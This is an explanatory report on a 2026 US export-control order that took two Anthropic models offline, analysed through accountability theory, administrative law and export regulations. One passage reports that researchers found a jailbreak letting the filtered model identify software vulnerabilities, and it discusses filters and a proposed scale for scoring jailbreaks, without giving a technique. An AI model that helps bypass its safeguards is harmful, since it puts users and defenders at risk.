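# Government emergency action against AI developers before standards are published, and the accountability that follows

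## What is the accountability gap between emergency action and published standards?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, it had not published any standard that the models had failed to meet.

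In an *emergency intervention*, a government restricts a developer or a model immediately, before any ordinary hearing or rulemaking. A *published standard* is a set of written requirements for developers or models that was public before the intervention. The *accountability gap* is the period in which a government has used a power but others have no public standard, stated reasons or independent review by which to judge that use. The gap can narrow while the restriction is still in force, for instance if the agency publishes its reasons or a court takes up the case. It can also outlast the restriction, because a government can lift a restriction without explaining why it was imposed.

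### What it means to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a definition narrow enough for an observer to check. Under his definition, an *actor* is accountable to a *forum* if it must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may suffer consequences as a result. In an emergency intervention, the actor is the department or the official who signed the order. The forum could be a court, a parliamentary committee, an audit office or even a journalist.

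Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition of accountability, because without it the actor is only handing over information. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and a minister may lose office under an unwritten rule.

Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. A published document gives a forum information to examine, but it doesn't require anyone to answer questions about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about decision records inside AI laboratories: a record provides answerability, and accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Control is also different from accountability. A department that can take a model offline within hours has a great deal of control over the developer, but that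 doesn't determine who can call the department to account.

Bovens's definition does not mention a standard, and a forum can in principle decide what good conduct would have been after hearing the explanation. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "formulating and applying normative standards" among the tasks of accountability, so the standards could be written after the action. A missing standard probably does more harm in some forums than in others. Legislators can condemn an order because they think it unwise, but judges are more constrained. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal standards. Where no such standard exists, a court can hold an official to little beyond the outer limits of the statute.

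In AI policy, people mostly use "accountability" to talk about companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a 2025 law on advanced AI that requires developers to write governance frameworks and report safety incidents. Under that law, developers answer to the state. The accountability gap concerns the government's own duty to answer to courts, the legislature and the public. The two are easy to confuse because an emergency order may also hold a company to account, but the government still has to account for its own conduct.

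Missing standards damage both relationships. A developer cannot show that it met a standard it has never seen, and a government that wants to penalise a careless developer will struggle to say what the developer did wrong. Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them adjust their behaviour beforehand. Developers with no standard to adjust to will try to guess what officials want. Six days after the June order, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that AI companies could find themselves "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy".

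Governments also lose out when the grounds for an emergency order stay private, because the official who drafts the next one can learn little from it. Bovens gives learning as a purpose of accountability, alongside popular control and the prevention of abuse. When officials must explain a decision in public, others in similar posts find out what works.

### Models, releases, rules and orders

A *frontier model* is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, but laws need a more precise definition. Under SB 53, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. That threshold is public, and a developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a different category,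 the *covered frontier model*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the benchmarking process for identifying such models is classified, so the public cannot see what qualifies a model as covered.

How a developer releases a model determines what a government can do about it later. A model's *weights* are the parameters it uses to turn inputs into outputs. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through a website or an API, an interface that other software can use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both offered this way. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), they were the same model, and Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

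A developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download, copy and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer that publishes the weights can no longer update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

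Regulators distinguish control before release, such as a compulsory test or a permit, from action after it, such as a suspension or a fine. Once a model's weights are published, regulators can no longer keep it out of circulation, but they can act against a hosted model for as long as it runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that customers can therefore lose a hosted frontier model to an administrative order at any time, without notice and usually with no remedy under their contracts. A mistaken order is only partly reversible, because the provider can switch the model back on but customers cannot recover the weeks they lost.

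The legal terms here come from the US *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A *rule* is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An *order* is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, including licensing decisions. Rules usually bind everybody and orders bind one company, but the Act allows a rule to have "general or particular applicability", so an agency can write one for a single firm. A *licence* is any form of agency permission, and the Act counts requiring, suspending or revoking one as a sanction.

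These labels affect what the public sees. The US government's *Reg Map*, a guide to rulemaking, lists what agencies must print in the Federal Register, the official gazette. The list includes substantive rules of general applicability and statements of general policy, but not an order to one company. The June order was a letter that required a licence for models customers were already using, although licensing is normally a form of control before release.

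### Five tests

Five questions help to show whether an emergency power leaves the government answerable for using it.

1. **Was the standard public?** A developer can comply only with a text it could read beforehand, and a reviewer needs the same text to judge the government's act.
2. **Were reasons given?** Without them nobody can tell a sound judgement from a mistake, or prepare an answer to it.
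3. **Was there a time limit?** An emergency measure with no end date can turn into permanent policy that never went through the ordinary procedure.
4. **Could an independent body review the act?** An agency that has just declared an emergency has little incentive to find that there was none.
5. **Was there a remedy for error?** If a finding of error changes nothing, the party that the government wrongly restricted bears the whole cost.

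Reasons, review and remedy follow from Bovens's definition of accountability. The public standard gives the reviewer something to judge the government's action against, and the time limit makes the government justify itself by a set date rather than whenever it chooses.

### Closing a restaurant on the spot

Suppose a food inspector in England finds sewage rising through the floor of a restaurant kitchen. Under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, the inspector can close the kitchen immediately by serving a notice, without a hearing or court order. The inspector must be satisfied that the premises, the equipment or a process poses an imminent risk of injury to health. That standard is public, and the inspector must post a copy of the notice where people at the premises will see it.

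The notice lapses unless the local authority applies to a magistrates' court within three days, counting the day of service. Weekends and bank holidays don't count under the Regulations, so in this case the authority has until the end of Tuesday, and it must warn the owner at least a day before it applies. Once the authority has applied, the notice stands until the court decides or the authority drops the case. The deadline brings the dispute to court quickly, but the decision may still take time.

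The magistrates decide for themselves whether the risk exists. If they confirm the closure, the owner can appeal to the Crown Court. An owner who has repaired the drain can ask the authority to certify that the danger is over. The authority must decide within 14 days and give reasons if it refuses, and it may have to defend the refusal before the magistrates.

The authority must compensate the owner for any loss the closure caused unless it applied to the court in time and the court finds that the risk was present when the inspector served the notice. It must pay even if the inspector made an honest mistake. If the owner repairs the drain on Saturday and reopens on Sunday, the authority still has to go to court to be safe from a claim. Medway Council's *Make a complaint* page explains to business owners that a court must confirm an emergency closure, and that they have a right to compensation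 if the authority shut their premises without good reason.

English law is weakest on reasons, because the regulation on emergency notices does not itself require the inspector to put them in the notice. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Food Code 2022*, a model text for state and local governments to adopt, also allows an inspector's agency to suspend a restaurant's permit without a prior hearing if it finds an imminent health hazard, but the notice must state the reasons and cite the provisions violated. The agency must reinspect within two business days of a written request and hold an appeal hearing within five business days of a request for one.

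In other respects, the American text gives the owner less protection. The hearing officer may work for the same agency if they did not inspect the restaurant or take part in the decision. The officer can cancel the suspension, but the provisions on suspension include no right to compensation. The suspension lasts until the agency confirms that the hazard is gone, with no set end date.

In both systems the government acts first and justifies itself within days, so acting quickly is not the problem. Stock exchanges go further by halting trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, a stop that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "was written when everyone was calm".

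The food rules also suggest that a published standard can be quite general. The test of "imminent risk of injury" works because somebody other than the inspector applies it to the facts. A government that cannot yet say exactly which capabilities make a model too dangerous could still publish a general test and let a reviewer apply it. The comparison is limited, though, because evidence that a model could help hostile hackers may be both contested and secret, while sewage on a kitchen floor is easy to recognise and magistrates do not need a security clearance to hear about it.

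An agency can act in secret and still give some reasons. In its June letter, the department warned Anthropic of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters account relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so outside forums had no official explanation to question. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the dispute, objected to the process rather than the power itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the day the letter arrived, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process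 that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

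## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Through this programme, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its strongest models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

US officials knew that the release was coming. Anthropic had worked with the government and outside groups for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, but accounts differ on how far officials endorsed the result. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a republished Financial Times story, reports that agencies inside the Commerce Department had approved the model for launch, according to people close to the matter. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic told the government about the release several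 times and the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In both accounts, officials had a chance to raise concerns before the public got the model.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* (a way past a model's safeguards) that let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

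### Ninety minutes

The government and Anthropic agree that they talked on Friday 12 June, but they disagree about how much warning the company had. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Politico account that export controls were "a last resort". An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat", gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no further details.

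The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. If the 90-minute deadline ran from the 1 p.m. call, it expired almost three hours before the company had a written order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the letter. The earlier time is more likely, because it comes from someone at the company and fits Herrera and Nolan's sequence, in which the deadline came before the controls. Either way, Anthropic had hours at most to answer a concern that it says nobody had described in detail.

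### From a ban on foreign nationals to a worldwide shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model to any destination or gave it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He did not order the company to switch anything off. US export law treats some releases of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exports to that person's home country, known as *deemed exports*. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give either model to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, just as it did for a customer in Toronto. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

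US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so in principle Americans at home could have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that the order would have had a far smaller effect if Anthropic had collected nationality data, which it avoided doing to protect privacy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic had little room for a more selective response because it had only a few hours to act and no record of its users' nationalities.

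### What the letter contained

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies of the unpublished letter, and that Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. The letter was an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for something no public rule lists. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

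Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The licence requirement would last "until further notice", and the letter explained how to apply for a licence, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited as his authority a regulation on foreign military intelligence and a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used before. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes the stated danger as "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence purposes or users.

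Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and he did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's conversation with officials. The licence requirement's geographical scope is also hard to reconcile with the stated danger, because it covered citizens of every foreign country, while the regulation deals with a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela.

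Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for needing the restrictions. Reuters, in a story Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), presented the fear of diversion as his reason. Both accounts fit the same document, because Lutnick named a type of risk but gave no facts connecting these two models to it.

### Diversion or misunderstanding?

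Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It believed the Amazon report had prompted the order, and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities.

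Many security specialists sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic chose its reviewer and ran its own comparison, so neither the review nor the comparison is independent evidence. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view correctly, it is stronger evidence.

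An administration official responded to the comparison with other models by telling Axios that they fell below the level Mythos had set and so did not pose the same threat. The official was judging the model by what it could do, whereas Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had actually produced. The official's concern has some merit, because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind filters and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But all of this was equally true on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

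Reporters also found motives that had little to do with Amazon. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, describe officials' anger over the Glasswing programme. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told it about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

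These suspicions match the letter's language about diversion better than the Amazon report does. Other officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that the administration called unrelated. Outsiders cannot tell which concern was decisive. This uncertainty was a practical problem for Anthropic, because a better filter might address Amazon's findings but would not change who already had access to Mythos.

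### How access returned

Calls continued over the weekend, and on Monday 15 June senior Anthropic technical staff met officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, at the Commerce Department. It was unclear what would satisfy the government. One US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, but according to other press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie and Anthropic both consider the second standard unattainable. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, although the two sides were soon working on a deal again. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

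Lutnick granted a partial exemption on 26 June. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Including the organisations' foreign employees avoided the problem of checking nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

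Fable 5 remained under the controls, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the heavily filtered one. This makes sense if the department cared most about who was using the model, since it could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. It is harder to explain if the only problem was a flaw in Fable's filters.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

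The order is usually said to have lasted 18 days, from 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June, or 19 if both dates are counted. Fable 5 users lost access for between 18 and 19 days, from about 10 p.m. on 12 June until some time on 1 July. The organisations in the annex received clearance for Mythos 5 after 14 days. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the order arrived.

### Could the conditions guide another developer?

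Anthropic accepted three conditions, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from the letter that Reuters saw:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The first condition is too vague to work as a standard. Any large developer could say it already looks for security risks, and the condition does not specify which risks matter or how much remaining risk is acceptable. The second is a promise to help write protocols, so a rival developer would have nothing to comply with until someone wrote them. The reporting duty comes closest to a standard, because another company could adopt it if the government defined "malicious activity" and set a deadline for reports. Even then, a developer could not use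 it to determine whether a model was safe enough to release.

The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick also kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments, without defining criteria or promising notice, a hearing or an appeal. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, was more positive, telling Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters that there now appeared to be a process for standards for US models. Such a process may exist, but a developer preparing a release in July could not have read the standards.

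Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement. It said its new filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, which is useful to know but covers only one finding. The company also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Other developers could use such a scale, but in June it was only an industry draft, and Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

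### Who bore the costs

Anthropic lost its two newest products while preparing to go public, and the order did not affect OpenAI's leading models. Spencer Fane points out that the government imposed and lifted the controls through private communications with Anthropic, without notifying the businesses that depended on the models. Many contracts also did not provide for an 18-day suspension, because they offer credits for short outages and termination rights for long ones. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order.

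Some problems continued after 1 July. Anthropic warned that the new filter would block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that, days after the model returned, some users complained that it performed worse than before.

The order directly barred Anthropic's foreign staff, whatever their role, from using models their own company had built. It also barred foreign staff at American customers. The bar ended for Mythos 5 with the exemption of 26 June and for Fable 5 when the order was withdrawn four days later.

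Allied governments lost access along with adversaries. Gizmodo reported that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Financial Times that this was exactly when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. If the model was as powerful as officials feared, taking it away from defenders also harmed security.

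### The order of 12 June under the five tests

Anthropic had no public standard it could have used to check Fable 5 before release. The regulation on military intelligence was public, but it did not say which abilities or weaknesses would make an AI model an unacceptable risk. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary testing process. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that this process could not yet have been in operation.

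Anthropic received a written reason that named a category of risk, and it heard some evidence orally, but the department told the public nothing. At best, the government partly met the standard of giving reasons, because the written reason did not mention the jailbreak that Anthropic was trying to fix.

**Time limit.** "Until further notice" set no date by which Lutnick had to renew the order or justify it again.

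The letter directed Anthropic to apply for a licence, but the application went to the same department that had imposed the requirement. Getting an independent review would have required a lawsuit.

A licence could have restored access from the day the department granted it, but it could not have compensated Anthropic or its customers for the time already lost, even if officials had concluded that the order was a mistake.

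## How can an export-control order come before a rule, and does a rule usually follow?

The US Commerce Department can restrict an export by publishing a rule for everyone or by writing to a single company. The letter can come first, and export law does not require the department to follow it with a rule. Lutnick was therefore using a recognised type of order when he wrote to Anthropic in June. It is much less clear that such an order can cover people who only send questions to a model on the company's own servers.

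The main statute is the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls on civilian technology, applies the Act through detailed rules called the *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR).

### Items, exports and the control list

Export controls apply to *items*, which BIS divides into commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce or use another item. For example, a machine tool is a commodity, and the instructions for building it are technology.

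The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code, the form of a program that a programmer writes, to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Releasing object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export. A company can therefore usually let a foreign employee in Texas run a controlled program, but it may need a licence before it shows that employee the source code.

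A deemed export is treated as going to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a company may need a licence for one engineer but not another. Such licensing is a routine part of employing foreign researchers at the universities, biochemical firms and computer companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page lists as typical licence holders.

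*15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines a "release" as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone sharing either in speech or writing.

To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter compares it with the entries on the Commerce Control List and then checks the rules for the destination. Each entry has a classification number and describes an item by its technical characteristics. Two companies with the same product can check separately before they ship anything, and should get the same answer.

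End-use rules can require a licence for any item subject to the regulations, even one that is not on the control list, because of who will use it and for what. One of these rules covers military intelligence.

### How a letter bypasses the list

The military-intelligence rule ordinarily requires an exporter to get a licence only if it knows that the item is intended for military-intelligence use. Officials can also send a company an is-informed letter telling it that the risk is unacceptable. From then on, the company needs a licence for the exports they specify, whatever it knows about the intended use.

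The Bureau of Industry and Security can give this notice by writing to the company, amending the regulations in the Federal Register, or publishing a separate notification there. The power Lutnick used therefore did not require secrecy, and the department could have published the notice on the day it took effect.

If officials learn that a factory in China is working on weapons, they can use a private letter to stop a supplier's next shipment without alerting the factory or waiting for a rule. Just Security reports that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The June letter, however, covered every foreign buyer of two products.

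Anthropic could apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial. An applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic presumably had no such information about an ordinary customer, such as an accountant in Lyon. Officials could still have granted a licence, but the published policy gave the company little reason to expect one.

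### The two grounds in the June letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds as section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technology, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence.

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to set up a continuing process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a notice and comment period.

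The Commerce Secretary must then establish controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out that process. The controls can be interim, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress wrote the is-informed letter into the statute. The dispute is over whether Commerce can send the letter before the technology is identified.

The government's best argument is that "interim" implies a stopgap, which would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for the full process. The process is also meant to be ongoing, and the public part of it began years ago. In a November 2018 notice, BIS asked how it should define and identify emerging technologies, and listed artificial intelligence as one of the categories (Akin Gump, *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments*, 2018).

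But the Secretary's power covers only technology that the departments have already "identified". Asking industry which kinds of AI might deserve control does not amount to identifying frontier models with advanced cyber abilities, and the question was more than seven years old by June 2026. If the Secretary could control whatever he considered to be emerging, the steps in subsection (a) would have no effect. On the text alone, this narrower reading is the stronger one. The departments may have made a classified finding about these models, but any public comment period would be publicly known.

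In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked whether Lutnick would use notice-and-comment rulemaking if he meant to apply the control generally.

In January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control aimed at foreign military intelligence services. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (BIS, 2021) explains that the Export Control Reform Act directs the President to control exports, and some activities of Americans, connected with these services. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of countries under tighter US restrictions. The organisations it lists include Russia's GRU and the intelligence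 arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The definition of a military-intelligence *end use* is narrow. It covers only developing, producing, operating, maintaining or otherwise working on certain listed military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. A Chinese officer who used Fable 5 to look for flaws in a hospital's software might not meet that definition. The government would do better to rely on the *end user*, because BIS can also act on an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a covered organisation, and the officer works for one.

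This ground has a practical advantage over section 4817 because BIS does not have to identify an emerging technology first. BIS still needs an "item" and an "export", and the risk has to involve the countries in the rule.

### Why the department did not have to consult

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, and courts can set aside arbitrary action. ECRA exempts functions carried out under it from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and licensing, and from its chapter on judicial review (section 4821 of the U.S. Code). The exceptions concern penalties. For example, a company can have a formal hearing before BIS fines it for breaking the rules, but has no equivalent right when it only receives a new licence requirement.

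The Export Administration Act, which preceded ECRA, had a similar exemption. An appendix to a National Academies study argued that this exemption initially deprived exporters of any review of adverse decisions, and that courts could review more of these decisions without endangering national security if they kept to legal questions and stayed out of foreign policy. Congress kept the exemption anyway. Section 4821 does not rule out every lawsuit, but a challenger needs a legal basis outside the APA.

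The APA exemption also leaves some duties in place. ECRA itself requires the comment period in section 4817, so the exemption does not obviously cancel it. The exemption also omits section 552 of title 5, which contains the Freedom of Information Act and the duty to publish general rules in the Federal Register. Where section 4817 does not apply, BIS can therefore adopt a general rule without seeking public comment, but it still has to publish the rule. If it instead sends a letter to one company, it avoids publication too.

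Congress is also told less about letters than about amendments to the regulations. The President must give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed amendment and explain the reasons for it, but this duty does not cover letters because they do not amend the regulations. However, because Lutnick relied on section 4817, the department must cover the June order in a report it sends to eight committees at least every 180 days. The statute does not require the department to publish the report.

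### Is a hosted model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, while the regulations use "required". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. It adds that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

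The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word more naturally refers to things like blueprints and diagrams. Mayer Brown notes that it has been in the definition since at least 1996, when nobody drafting export rules had products like today's AI models in mind.

The government has a better argument based on what the models produce. If a user asks for working code to exploit a flaw, the answer may contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Mayer Brown says BIS may have been targeting these offensive outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. On that view, some conversations with Fable 5 would release technology. Most would not, but the order covered those too, including harmless requests such as translating a menu.

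The department could try calling the models software, since the military-intelligence rule applies to any item. But the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code, and a customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees no source code. BIS had also decided earlier that people who use software on a remote server are not receiving an export of it. So the government probably needs the models, or at least their answers, to count as technology.

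### Is remote use an export?

BIS published its views on cloud computing in three advisory opinions, each a reply to a company's question. The opinions don't mention AI models, but cloud companies have relied on them for years.

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or sending the user any commodity, software or technology. This meant the provider did not have to ask about users' nationality. Consistent with this advice, Anthropic had no records of its users' nationality, so a ban on foreign users led to a worldwide shutdown.

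In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign IT administrators who looked after its servers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).

The closest comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The company that asked for it wanted to let customers use all the features of a program online without downloading it. BIS explained that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 and reads the reply is doing much the same thing. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought the opinion completed the explanation of how online software companies could serve foreign users without export licences.

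The opinions leave the government some room to reach a different conclusion about AI models. In the 2014 opinion, BIS conceded that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran programs the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that does the work. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. A model that can write an exploit on request is very different from rented processing time, and an agency may change its position as products change.

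The government's argument is strongest for some of Anthropic's own foreign staff. An engineer who can read the model's source code or copy its weights may well receive technology, and the 2011 opinion on server administrators would not settle that question. But the June order also barred foreign employees who only used the finished product.

Even if the department was entitled to change its interpretation, it gave no warning. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. Developers therefore did have public guidance on remote access, and it suggested that they didn't need a licence.

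Congress was considering the same question. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January for a bill that would let BIS control remote access to items as well as their export. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the new power would depend on a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

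Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS needs extra authority to regulate remote access. The inference is reasonable, but a vote in one chamber is only modest evidence of what a 2018 statute means. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The opinions are better evidence because BIS was interpreting its own rules in them.

The government could have restricted online access in a less ambitious way. ECRA also lets it control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. Under the 2009 opinion, cloud providers could already need a licence for a service if they knew it would directly assist missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. A similar restriction on serving military intelligence organisations would not have required the government to call a chat session an export, and a bank in Toronto would have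 remained free to use Fable 5.

### Can a risk from a few countries justify a worldwide ban?

The military-intelligence rule requires a risk involving particular countries, but it does not say that BIS can only restrict exports *to* those countries. This helps the government, because diverted goods usually pass through a harmless destination first, and the rule covers the listed countries' military intelligence organisations "wherever located". A Russian officer, for example, could open an account from Vienna under a false name. If a provider cannot tell who its users are, a licence requirement for China and Russia alone might achieve very little.

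Mayer Brown partly accepts this argument, saying that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis to fear that foreign military intelligence might use the models. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent".

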